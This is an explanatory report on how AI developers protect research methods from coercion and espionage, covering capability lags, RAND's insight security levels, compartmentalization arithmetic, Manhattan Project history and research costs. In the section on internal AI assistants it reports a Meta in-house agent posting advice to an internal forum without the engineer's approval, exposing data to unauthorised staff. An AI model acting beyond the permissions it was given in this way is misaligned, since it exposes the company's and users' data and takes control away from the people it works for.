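| Nine tests in five fields, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from China | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The figures vary partly because the lag grows each day until the next release, when it drops again. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

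The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the skill. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a gap of six to 12 months. A week later, a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found the model well behind in cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, it never ran code of its choosing; the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

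The trend is also unclear. By AISI's tests, the cybersecurity gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind Barry's figure come from only a few tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months.

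None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, because they measure the lag in capability rather than the lag in methods. Followers also trail because they have less computing power, so the capability lag can overstate how much they have left to learn. Distillation has the opposite effect, and Buck and Anders think it makes the capability lag understate how far behind the algorithms of open-weight models are.

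These measures may also understate the lag, because they mostly count from a model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI worked on Q* for at least ten months before releasing o1. If a developer has known a method for ten months when it releases a model, and a follower matches that model three months later, the follower may be 13 months behind on the method. Someone who coerced a researcher at the start of that period could have gained most of that time.

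### Whether secrets will last longer

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which should shorten the time a secret stays valuable if everyone benefits equally. If they tripled the pace of research at every company, the recipient in the first example would find the method in month 3 instead of month 9. The leak would still come in month 5 if people changed jobs at the old rate, so coercion in month 1 would gain two months instead of four. But each month would contain three times as much progress, so the gain, measured at the old pace, would rise from four months to six. Buck and Anders similarly note about their own estimate that two months of foresight covers far more when research speeds up.

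Competition has also shortened the time between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could now hold back a leading model for so long. Even when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, it published test results one month after it began using the model internally. Rivals can learn from such results what is possible, though not the method used to achieve it.

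Secrets could stay valuable for longer because companies won't all speed up equally. Epoch AI notes that developers with more computing power can run more copies of the best models on their own research. If this gave one company a secure lead, it would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Buck and Anders expect that gossip might also decline during very rapid progress. If the leak in the first example never came and the recipient's own research went no faster than before, the recipient would have to wait until month 9 for the secret, so coercion in month 1 would gain it eight months.

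Products can also hide methods. Developers increasingly sell finished tools, such as coding assistants and research agents, whose users often can't tell what the underlying model is doing. Transparency rules, by contrast, require some disclosure. California's SB-53 requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Such a report could show officials that a powerful model exists, but it need not describe how the company trained it, and it doesn't go to rivals.

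How long a research secret stays valuable will probably depend more on when companies release their models than on how fast research moves. Rivals took between a few weeks and a few months to build reasoning models once o1 was public, but none had released one in the ten months before that. The secret lasted mainly because OpenAI kept quiet, not because the method was difficult. Faster research shortens the time rivals need to copy a model after its release, but a company that holds back its best models can extend the period before release for as long as it stays ahead and its staff keep quiet.

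## Dividing knowledge among staff

A secret that depends on staff keeping quiet is safer when fewer of them know it. Intelligence agencies therefore compartmentalize secrets, so that each person learns only the parts their work requires. With knowledge divided this way, a coerced researcher can reveal only the parts of a method they know.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had recently begun to limit who knew about each of its "compute multipliers", the design improvements that make training more efficient. Very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Amodei added that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. The practice is probably limited across the industry, since Buck and Anders mention only "some compartmentalization" at AI companies.

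### How RAND arrived at compartmentalization

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organising principle for protecting insights. They consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written worksheets, and held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The specialists judged which of the 44 catalogued attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and how well defences would work. They answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from one to five. The researchers compared the attack and defence scores to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or stricter than necessary.

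An insight can exist in many places at once, so a company has to protect every laptop, document and person that holds it, or reduce their number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalization as an aspiration to keep each insight in one guarded place, and a compromise because staff need the insights to do their work. The practical aim is for any one theft or betrayal to reveal only part of what the company knows.

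The specialists strongly agreed on this principle. They disagreed about strict measures that would slow research, mainly over whether the protection justified the drawbacks for a given company. Four members of the panel were security engineers, four had led security teams and three specialised in spying through people, but only one was listed as an expert in AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a spy would exploit a company where everyone knows everything than whether AI research can be divided at all.

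### The five levels

RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) each correspond to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, and RAND assumes that the matching protections for model weights are in place at each one.

| Level | Attacker | How staff share knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Any employee can read any insight |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it |
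| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments have codewords, membership lists, their own nondisclosure agreements and monitored transfers |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's full resources | Top compartments have separate buildings, networks and suppliers, and nobody works in two of them |

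According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two levels place little burden on a company, the third brings noticeable constraints, and the last two would change how it operates. They say the lower four levels should "likely" stop all or most of the attackers they are meant to stop, but for ISL5, the top level, they say only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

Each company has to decide how to divide knowledge among its staff. RAND's examples include separating new model designs from data processing, current capabilities from future research, and general methods from those that could make a model dangerous. A boundary protects best against coercion when the knowledge on each side is of little use by itself. Separating model designs from data processing offers limited protection, because a rival that learned only how the company filters its data could use the same filtering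 for its own models right away.

### One researcher's question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team at her company has developed a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. To decide which data to collect next, Chen has to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. The RAND scenario mainly concerns what a hacker could get by breaking into her account, which differs from what someone would get by threatening her.

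With almost no security in place, a colleague pastes the full training recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, along with the settings and the analysis behind them. Chen downloads it to her laptop. A coercer could get the whole recipe from her or from any of the others. Something like this could plausibly happen at a real company. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, cites former employees as saying that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly discusses work on Slack, though that doesn't mean anyone posts training recipes there.

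At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, and Chen reads the recipe in the other team's repository. Her coercer still learns the whole recipe. The log would show that she opened the file, but any employee could have opened it, and she had a good reason to.

At ISL2, Chen can't open the repository. Her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary of how efficiency changes with the data. Under coercion, Chen could now reveal the summary, what she knows of her own team's work, and who runs the recipe team, but not the recipe itself, because she has never seen it.

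At ISL3 the recipe team becomes a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen's team becomes SUMMIT. A member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. At a first meeting, the coercer would learn about as much from Chen as at ISL2. But if the coercer then told her to find out more, she could no longer get the recipe by persuading a helpful colleague, and repeated requests to several compartments would look suspicious.

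At ISL4, two members of ALPINE have to approve the summary. The company puts a unique mark in Chen's copy, re-encrypts it for SUMMIT and tracks every document she bases on it. A hacker who controlled every SUMMIT server would learn nothing from ALPINE's own files. These measures don't reduce what a coercer could learn by making Chen talk. A hidden mark in a file doesn't survive when someone describes the contents aloud, although a false detail planted in the text might.

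At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who can't see the technical content pass on her request. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. A coercer can get the same summary from Chen but can't learn from her whom to threaten next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that an adversary would have to recruit or coerce someone in each compartment, and so would need more resources as the number of compartments grew.

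Most of the reduction in what Chen could disclose therefore comes at ISL2, one of the two cheapest levels. The more expensive levels make the boundary harder to get around and, at ISL5, hide the people on the other side. But Chen only needed part of the recipe. ALPINE's own researchers know all of it at every level, so someone who successfully threatened one of them would get it even at ISL5. Stricter levels protect the recipe from this only by reducing the number of people who know all of it and making them harder to find.

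### Limits on people and locks on files

RAND's security levels include some measures that limit what a person knows and others that only protect files. Only the limits on knowledge reduce what a researcher can reveal under threat.

| Measure | Level | Effect on what a threatened researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know sharing | ISL2 | The researcher never learns other teams' methods |
| Sanitized summaries | ISL2 in simple form, ISL3 formally | The researcher knows a result but not how another team got it |
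| Software that puts the parts together only when a job runs | ISL3 | An engineer may be able to run a recipe without reading all of it |
| No staff in two top compartments | ISL5 | No single member of staff can describe the whole |
| File tagging and copy tracking | ISL3 and ISL4 | None |
| Separate encryption keys | ISL4 | None |
| Two people needed to open a file | ISL4 | None: both can read it and remember it |
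| Searches at the exit | ISL4 | None: a search can find a drive but not a memory |

The file measures still stop hackers and make it harder for a coerced employee to fetch documents from another compartment. But a company could spend heavily on new encryption at ISL4 without making its researchers any less useful to someone who threatened them.

One ISL4 measure may make coercion easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation for people in privileged roles because a stand-in may notice signs of misuse, but the stand-in also learns secrets. If a compartment of 20 people replaced two of them each year, after five years 30 people would have worked in it. Only some of what the ten former members knew would be out of date by then.

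At ISL5, a person who moves between top compartments may have to wait through a cooling-off period so that they don't have fresh knowledge of both. Rivals have rebuilt some important methods within months, so even a short wait could make much of what the person knows less valuable. It would barely reduce the value of knowing an idea like the attention mechanism, which has stayed useful for years.

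### How risk grows with the number of holders

Nevo's calculation for staff with access to weights also works for the holders of an insight, meaning the people who know it well enough to pass it on. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of being successfully coerced in a year, the chance of at least one disclosure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, 400 holders give a chance of about 87%, and 20 holders give about 10%. If the secret loses its value after six months, these chances fall to 63% and 5%.

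Suppose a method has five parts, each known to a separate compartment of 20 people. A coercer who wants the whole method needs a disclosure from every compartment. Each compartment has a 9.5% chance of leaking, so the chance that all five leak is 0.095⁵, or about eight in a million. But if one research leader knows all five parts, that person alone can disclose the whole method, and the chance of total loss rises to 0.5%, more than 600 times as high. The last column below shows the same calculation for a coercer with ten times the success rate.

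| Who knows what | At least one part leaks (p = 0.5%) | Everything leaks (p = 0.5%) | Everything leaks (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people know everything | 87% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 people know everything | 39% | 39% | 99% |
| 20 people know everything | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| Five compartments of 20 | 39% | 0.0008% | 11% |
| Five compartments of 20 and one leader who knows all five parts | 40% | 0.5% | 15% |
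| Five compartments of 20 and ten such leaders | 42% | 5% | 47% |

Dividing 100 people into five compartments doesn't change the 39% chance that someone discloses something, but it reduces how much they can disclose. If the five parts of the method are equally valuable and each is useful alone, the company can expect to lose 39% of the method's value when everyone knows everything, and 9.5% when the compartments are separate. The eight-in-a-million chance that all five parts leak is the relevant figure only if the parts are worthless without one another. Most methods probably fall between these two cases, since an established rival can test one borrowed technique at a time.

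*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses similar mathematics to estimate how long a large group could keep a conspiracy secret. Its formula is L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where *t* is the time in years and φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for *N* conspirators. With the same *p*, it gives a 58% chance of disclosure within a year for 400 people and 9% for 20. The figure for 400 is lower than 87% because φ cannot exceed one expected failure a year, however large the group. In a correction, Grimes explains that the risk has to be added up over time when the number of people changes. By the simpler formula above, a compartment that grew steadily from 20 people to 60 during a year would have an 18% chance of a disclosure instead of 10%. Grimes considered only leaks from inside the group, not exposure by outsiders, so the model does not account for a coercer.

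That omission matters because the figures above are based on everyone being equally likely to give way, whereas a coercer would choose the people who are easiest to threaten, and would prefer a leader who knows all five parts to a junior researcher who knows one. In the table, raising *p* tenfold makes total loss from five separate compartments about 14,000 times as likely, so the figure of eight in a million depends almost entirely on the opponent being weak or unselective.

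Small compartments still help against a coercer who chooses targets carefully. If 2% of researchers have a weakness that a foreign state could exploit, the state could expect to find eight such people among 400 who know a secret. If only 20 people know it, the state has a two-in-three chance of finding none.

The assumption that holders are independent also fails in practice. A researcher who gives way can tell the coercer who else knows the secret and what those people fear, which makes the next attempt easier. But if one target reports a threat, the company can warn the others, which makes later attempts harder.

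Nobody has measured *p*. If 5,000 people at frontier developers held valuable secrets, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 25 successful coercions a year, and none has been publicly confirmed. Victims have strong reasons to stay silent, but the true rate may well be lower than 0.5%. At 0.05%, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year would be 18% with 400 holders and 1% with 20. Whatever the rate, cutting holders from 400 to 20 divides the expected number of disclosures by 20.

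### Knowledge that staff already have

Compartments, like access controls, can only restrict what people have not yet learned. In June 2026 The Information reported that Noam Shazeer, whose work at Google underpinned the generative AI boom, was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that he took anything he shouldn't have, but Google can't remove what he learned there by setting up compartments afterwards.

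This problem shrinks over time as the secrets that staff already know lose their value. Suppose a developer makes discoveries at a steady rate, and each stays valuable for a year. Six months after the developer introduces compartments, half of its valuable secrets will be ones that staff learned under the old rules. After a year, none will be. Ideas that stay valuable for longer will remain exposed for longer, and the skill that people built up while they could see everything doesn't lose its value on a fixed schedule.

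### People who have to see the whole

A large training run combines a model design, a data mixture, a training recipe and the software that runs them, and someone has to decide whether they fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that banning staff from working in two top compartments is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields. They advise organising the work so that few people need to combine insights in this way.

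A leader can make some decisions without knowing the methods. If the ALPINE team reports that its recipe cuts computing costs by 30%, the leader can give the team more chips without learning how the recipe works. Failures are harder to handle this way. A run may fail because a data source works badly with a particular setting, and neither team can see this from its own work alone. The company could bring together one person from each of the five compartments to find the fault. If they spoke freely, five people would then know the whole method, and at a *p* of 0.5% the chance of total loss would be about 2.5% a year.

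A leader who knows every part only in outline may be a poorer source than the table implies, for the same reason that Brown's Scotsmen were less useful than Slater. But leaders know which engineers have the hands-on experience. A coercer can also identify leaders without an inside source, because they give talks and interviews. A company can hardly hide its head of research the way ISL5 hides the members of ALPINE from Chen.

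### Ideas too small to split, and colleagues who guess

Some secrets can't be divided among staff. The compute-optimal ratio, for example, is a single number. A company can only limit how many people know such a secret, and those people must include whoever plans the big training runs.

Colleagues can also work out the ratio from the model's size and the amount of training data. To hide it, the company would have to hide the model's size from the people who handle the data, or the amount of data from the people who build the model. But both groups need these figures to estimate how many chips and how much storage to reserve.

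Sanitized summaries can also reveal more than the company intends. Chen's summary describes how the recipe responds to different kinds of data, and a good researcher can infer something from that about how it works. If she could imagine 1,000 plausible recipes, and each answer from ALPINE ruled out half of those that remained, ten answers would be enough to identify the right one. Each answer might look harmless to the security officer who approved it. ISL3's monitoring can detect an unusual number of requests, but Chen's job may give her a legitimate reason to make ten in a year.

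*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, discusses a similar problem, which it calls compositional leakage. It recommends information-flow control, which tracks data as it moves and restricts where it may go, instead of only checking who opens a file at the start. Software can do this with data inside a computer system, but not with inferences that staff make in their heads.

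Colleagues' inferences are usually less reliable than what they read, so a coercer would have to test them. But a guess about how a method works is worth testing when the method's result is already known. If Chen says that ALPINE's recipe saves a great deal of computing power and seems to depend on the order of the data, a well-equipped rival has a promising place to start.

### Internal AI assistants

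Developers give their staff AI assistants that can search code, documents and messages. An assistant with access to everything can undo compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant may suggest a sensitive method to an engineer who is not allowed to open the repository it came from. Security staff at frontier developers told them this is a growing concern.

If an assistant answered any employee's question about any compartment, each of the 100 people in the example could obtain all five parts, and the chance of total loss would rise from eight in a million back to 39%. A coerced researcher who knew almost nothing could ask the assistant at work and bring back the answer. But unlike a conversation between colleagues, this would leave a record of the questions.

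According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team has a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. When a news story reveals something internal, the team gives the tool the text, and it finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access. Dividing knowledge among staff would make this search more useful, because the list might have 20 names instead of 400. But a coerced disclosure would rarely appear in the news, and anyone who could use the tool for other purposes could see every team's work.

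Restricted information can also get out because an AI assistant gives bad advice. The Information reported that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the flawed advice and exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled. The exposure was accidental and the data stayed inside the company, but compartments are meant to prevent internal exposure too.

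How well a company can prevent such leaks depends on how the assistant gets its information. If it searches files when someone asks a question, ordinary software can check the person's permissions before the search. *Agents That Know Too Much* treats this as the main safeguard because it limits what the assistant can see. Leaving the decision to the model is riskier. The survey cites tests in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions and role-based rules badly.

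Checking the user's permissions is not always enough. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, tests cases where the user is allowed to see all the material but the recipient of a message is not. The agent has to pass on the entries that the task requires and leave out the sensitive ones, which are often closely related. This would happen if an ALPINE researcher asked an agent to write Chen's summary. To describe how the recipe responds to data, the agent would need to read all of it, and it could give away the technique in one careless sentence.

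The problem is harder if the company has trained the assistant on its internal documents, because the information is then spread through the model's weights and there is no separate file to lock. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that such a model may reveal sensitive material to users without permission to see it, and proposes that a model should inherit the access restrictions of its training data. If this rule were applied strictly, only someone cleared for all five compartments could use an assistant trained on all five. At ISL5 no one would have that clearance, so the company would need five assistants, each trained without the other teams' work.

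Five separate assistants would be less helpful than one. Fortune (2026) describes the same conflict between usefulness and secrecy at intelligence agencies, and quotes an interviewee who calls it a Catch-22 because a model given enough information to do its job has been given too much. RAND's ISL4 bans coding assistants that send data to outside vendors, but does not address an internal assistant that serves several compartments. RAND's advice to minimise shared resources between compartments would cover such an assistant if a company applied it to AI tools as well as databases.

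AI agents could also reduce the number of people who know a whole method. If an agent combined the five parts and checked the result for faults, even the leader in the example might not need to know the full method. The full method would then be in the agent's working files and logs, which encryption and access controls can protect. This would help against coercion only if no single employee could get the method by asking the agent to explain it.

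## What dividing knowledge costs in research speed

When an AI developer divides its methods among compartments, researchers can't leak work they can't see, but they also can't use, check or improve it. This slows the developer's research somewhat, which could let a rival a few months behind catch up without stealing anything.

### Where the time goes

The most obvious loss is duplicated work, because teams that never hear about each other's failed experiments will repeat some of them. A list of those failures would be as useful to another team in the same organization as to a foreign rival.

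Mistakes also last longer when fewer people read the work. Suppose each colleague who looks at a design has a 10% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. With 20 readers, there is an 88% chance that someone notices, but with four the chance is 34%. If the error gets into a large training run, the developer may not find out until the run has used weeks of computing time.

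Some ideas come from combining two facts that different people know. If 100 people can talk freely, 4,950 pairs might do this. Dividing them into five sealed compartments of 20 leaves 950 pairs. Most of the lost pairs would never have produced anything, so the loss of ideas is probably much smaller than the loss of conversations, but nobody can tell in advance which conversations would have mattered.

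Tracing a fault across two compartments is slow because the teams must exchange questions and approved summaries. If a search takes six exchanges and each approval takes two working days, the approvals alone add 12 days. At ISL5, the strictest of RAND's levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions to the rules, even when systems are down.

Strict rules may also put off the people a developer most wants to hire. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers would join a startup if the alternative was moving to rural North Dakota for a secret project. Sella Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, since most staff don't need to read a frontier model's weights. Equally strict rules for methods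 would affect more people, because many more researchers need to know the methods for their work.

### Inventions the US government kept secret

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much compartments slow its research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no estimate. The best numbers are for a different kind of secrecy, which the US government imposed on inventors during the Second World War.

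Under a law of July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could suspend the patent application. The inventor had no right of appeal and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 applications. On 30 November 1945, it lifted nearly all of those still in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used archives to identify 8,475 of the applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. The study left out patents from the atomic bomb programme, most of which stayed secret after the war.

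Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents filed in different years. The secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 was usually hidden for less than a year. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited in later patents than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between technologies and years.

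The difference came from other inventors' citations. Secrecy had no such effect on how often the original inventors cited their own patents, presumably because they could keep building on what they knew. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Prolonged secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently keeping others from using the ideas.

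When the government made a larger share of a company's wartime patent applications in a field secret, the company was also less likely to patent in that field afterwards, and this lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Some may have switched to trade secrets instead of giving up on inventing, but Gross doubts this, because large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

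The secrecy orders succeeded in keeping the technology out of public view, though they measurably hindered other inventors. Gross tracked 1,143 new technical words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books only in 1945, as the secrecy ended.

The size of this effect inside an AI company is hard to estimate. A compartment hides a method from a few hundred colleagues rather than a whole industry, as a secrecy order did, but those colleagues are unusually well placed to use it. Controlled sharing may reduce the damage. Gross found no detectable loss of citations for companies with wartime research contracts, which could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted suppliers. This may have preserved much of the invention's usefulness. But these companies also had a government customer that wanted the work to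 continue, which could explain the result equally well.

### Groves's rules and the people who objected

The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build an atomic bomb, is a closer match, because it divided knowledge among people working towards one goal. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, allowed people secret information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required, according to the US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army split up factory blueprints so that no one could learn much about a plant from their own part, and it divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

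Even the laboratories needed written agreements to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that would benefit the work at both. Read literally, this required Chicago to withhold a fact useful only to Los Alamos. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to visit Chicago in person.

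Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, had already resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy on 26 April 1943 over these restrictions, after about a month at Los Alamos. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, writes that Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon and had to make do with scientists with little administrative experience and administrators with no scientific background.

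The largest claim of delay came from the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a committee of Congress after the war that the project could have realised 18 months earlier that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. He said nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". But Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and nobody can rerun the project without compartments to check his figure.

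People with less of a quarrel with Groves made milder complaints. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might be too tight. These objections and Condon's resignation make it hard to doubt that the rules slowed some of the science, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much.

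Delaying the scientists may not have delayed the bomb by the same amount. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw their work as only one of many critical components. If a factory needed another six months to produce enough uranium, a physicist who lost a month waiting for a document might not have held up the programme at all. Similarly, AI researchers who spend much of their time waiting for chips would lose less from slow communication than researchers who can test every idea immediately.

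### Oppenheimer's colloquium and Klaus Fuchs

Groves wanted the same divisions inside Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer did not adopt them. In May 1943 the laboratory started a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed technical problems across the project. Seidel writes that Groves called it a major security hazard, while Oppenheimer argued that people would keep secrets better if they understood why secrecy mattered. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale, but banned discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules. According to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

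Los Alamos also shared documents with anyone whose work would benefit from them, and it set no rules for conversation, only advising staff to think before speaking. In return, staff accepted tight limits on travel and contact with the outside world, which made the site in effect one large compartment. Fences surrounded both the laboratory and the town, censors read the mail, and residents could at first leave the area only in emergencies.

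This arrangement offered little protection against a spy on the inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation in 1944 and joined the Theoretical Division. He spied willingly for the Soviet Union, but someone under coercion could have revealed the same things. London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* reproduces his own list of what he handed over in one meeting near Los Alamos. It begins with classified data on "the whole problem of making an atom bomb" and goes on to the method of detonation, the possibility of a plutonium bomb and much of what was then known about implosion, or squeezing plutonium with explosives.

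Fuchs also gave his courier plans for the plutonium bomb, which became the blueprint for the first Soviet bomb in 1949. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that espionage also taught the Soviets what had worked and what had not. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was spying for them too, although he and Fuchs did not know about each other. The Soviets could therefore check Fuchs's material against Hall's, which confirmed and supplemented it.

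It is uncertain how much of this Fuchs owed to Oppenheimer's openness, and no source shows that he learned any of it at the colloquium. His job was to research implosion and calculate the energy of the explosion, so he would have known a great deal even under the strictest need-to-know rule. But the breadth of his list suggests that he knew more than one theorist's task required. A conference after the war provides better evidence of what an open meeting could expose. In April 1946 Edward Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos to review all the wartime work on the hydrogen bomb, and Fuchs attended, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990).

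Soviet agents also obtained information from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, even though both worked under Groves's stricter rules for dividing knowledge. The National Counterintelligence Center judges the Los Alamos material the most useful, which fits the view that dividing knowledge limits what a spy can reveal. But the bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, so its secrets would have been the most valuable under any rules.

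Groves himself put speed ahead of security in July 1943, when he cleared Oppenheimer for secret work although an Army counterintelligence officer had reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". He feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When a rival may already be ahead, losing a month of research can matter more than having a design stolen. For a developer with a secure lead, theft is the greater concern, because it may be the quickest way for anyone else to catch up.

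### Tenting at OpenAI

The most direct evidence from an AI company comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI, which had adopted a system called "tenting", in which only staff admitted to a project could learn about it. SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), says that during work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, tenting walled off code, data and even conversations between teams. Another summary, Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched* (2025), says the policy limited access to sensitive algorithms and new products.

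According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI had since become better at giving people the particular information they needed. If that is typical, compartments slow research most when they are new and managers have not yet worked out who needs what information.

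This account is anonymous and second-hand, and it includes no figure for the delay. OpenAI still released o1 before any rival had a comparable model, so tenting did not prevent the company from leading, though o1 might have arrived sooner without tenting. No similar account from staff at a frontier developer seems to have appeared in 2026.

### Whether researchers could live with it

The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether strict security was worth the cost, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that both sides generally accepted that it was needed and that its costs were high. Views on some measures varied with professional background. Some experts in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state.

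Some people who have worked under such conditions think the slowdown is bearable. A software developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped network (one not connected to the internet) in the Israeli military says that it was annoying but the work was quite possible. Colleagues there generally didn't share secrets because they understood why the secrets mattered, a reason close to the one Oppenheimer gave in defending the colloquium. The developer advises AI companies to start early, because a company with time to experiment could open a second secure office near employees' homes, while one that isolates its network in an emergency would probably just ban working from home.

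The change may be harder for an AI company than military experience suggests, because engineers, unlike soldiers, can resign to join a rival with more relaxed rules. Isolation also slows engineers more as they come to rely on AI tools, many of which run on other companies' servers. A frontier developer can run its own models inside the isolated network, but it would need a separate agreement to install each outside product there. Engineers inside the network could still share everything with each other, as the scientists at Los Alamos did. They would then keep most of their speed but lose the protection that compartments offer against coercion.

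RAND's comparison suggests that moderate restrictions are manageable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that security-conscious defence contractors and companies in other sensitive industries already maintain measures like those of ISL3, the level at which formal compartments begin. These companies still get work done, although few compete in a field where methods can become outdated in months.

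### A break-even example

Whether compartments pay for themselves depends on how much they slow research, how much they reduce the risk of a leak and how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. If compartments reduce a developer's research output by a fraction *s* for a year, it loses 12*s* months of progress. If they lower the chance of losing a secret from *q₀* to *q₁*, and the loss would cost *L* months of lead, the developer comes out ahead when

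(q₀ − q₁) × L > 12s

With a 10% slowdown, the developer loses 1.2 months over a year. If dividing knowledge cuts the chance of a four-month loss from 50% to 15%, it avoids an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 months, for a net gain of 0.2 months. If rivals would have found the method themselves within two months, the avoided loss is only 0.7 months, and the policy loses more time than it saves. The policy breaks even if the secret would otherwise have lasted about 3.4 months, which is close to the lead that a typical secret seems to provide.

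| Illustrative case | Research lost in a year | Expected loss avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month secret, 10% slowdown | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | Gain of 0.2 months |
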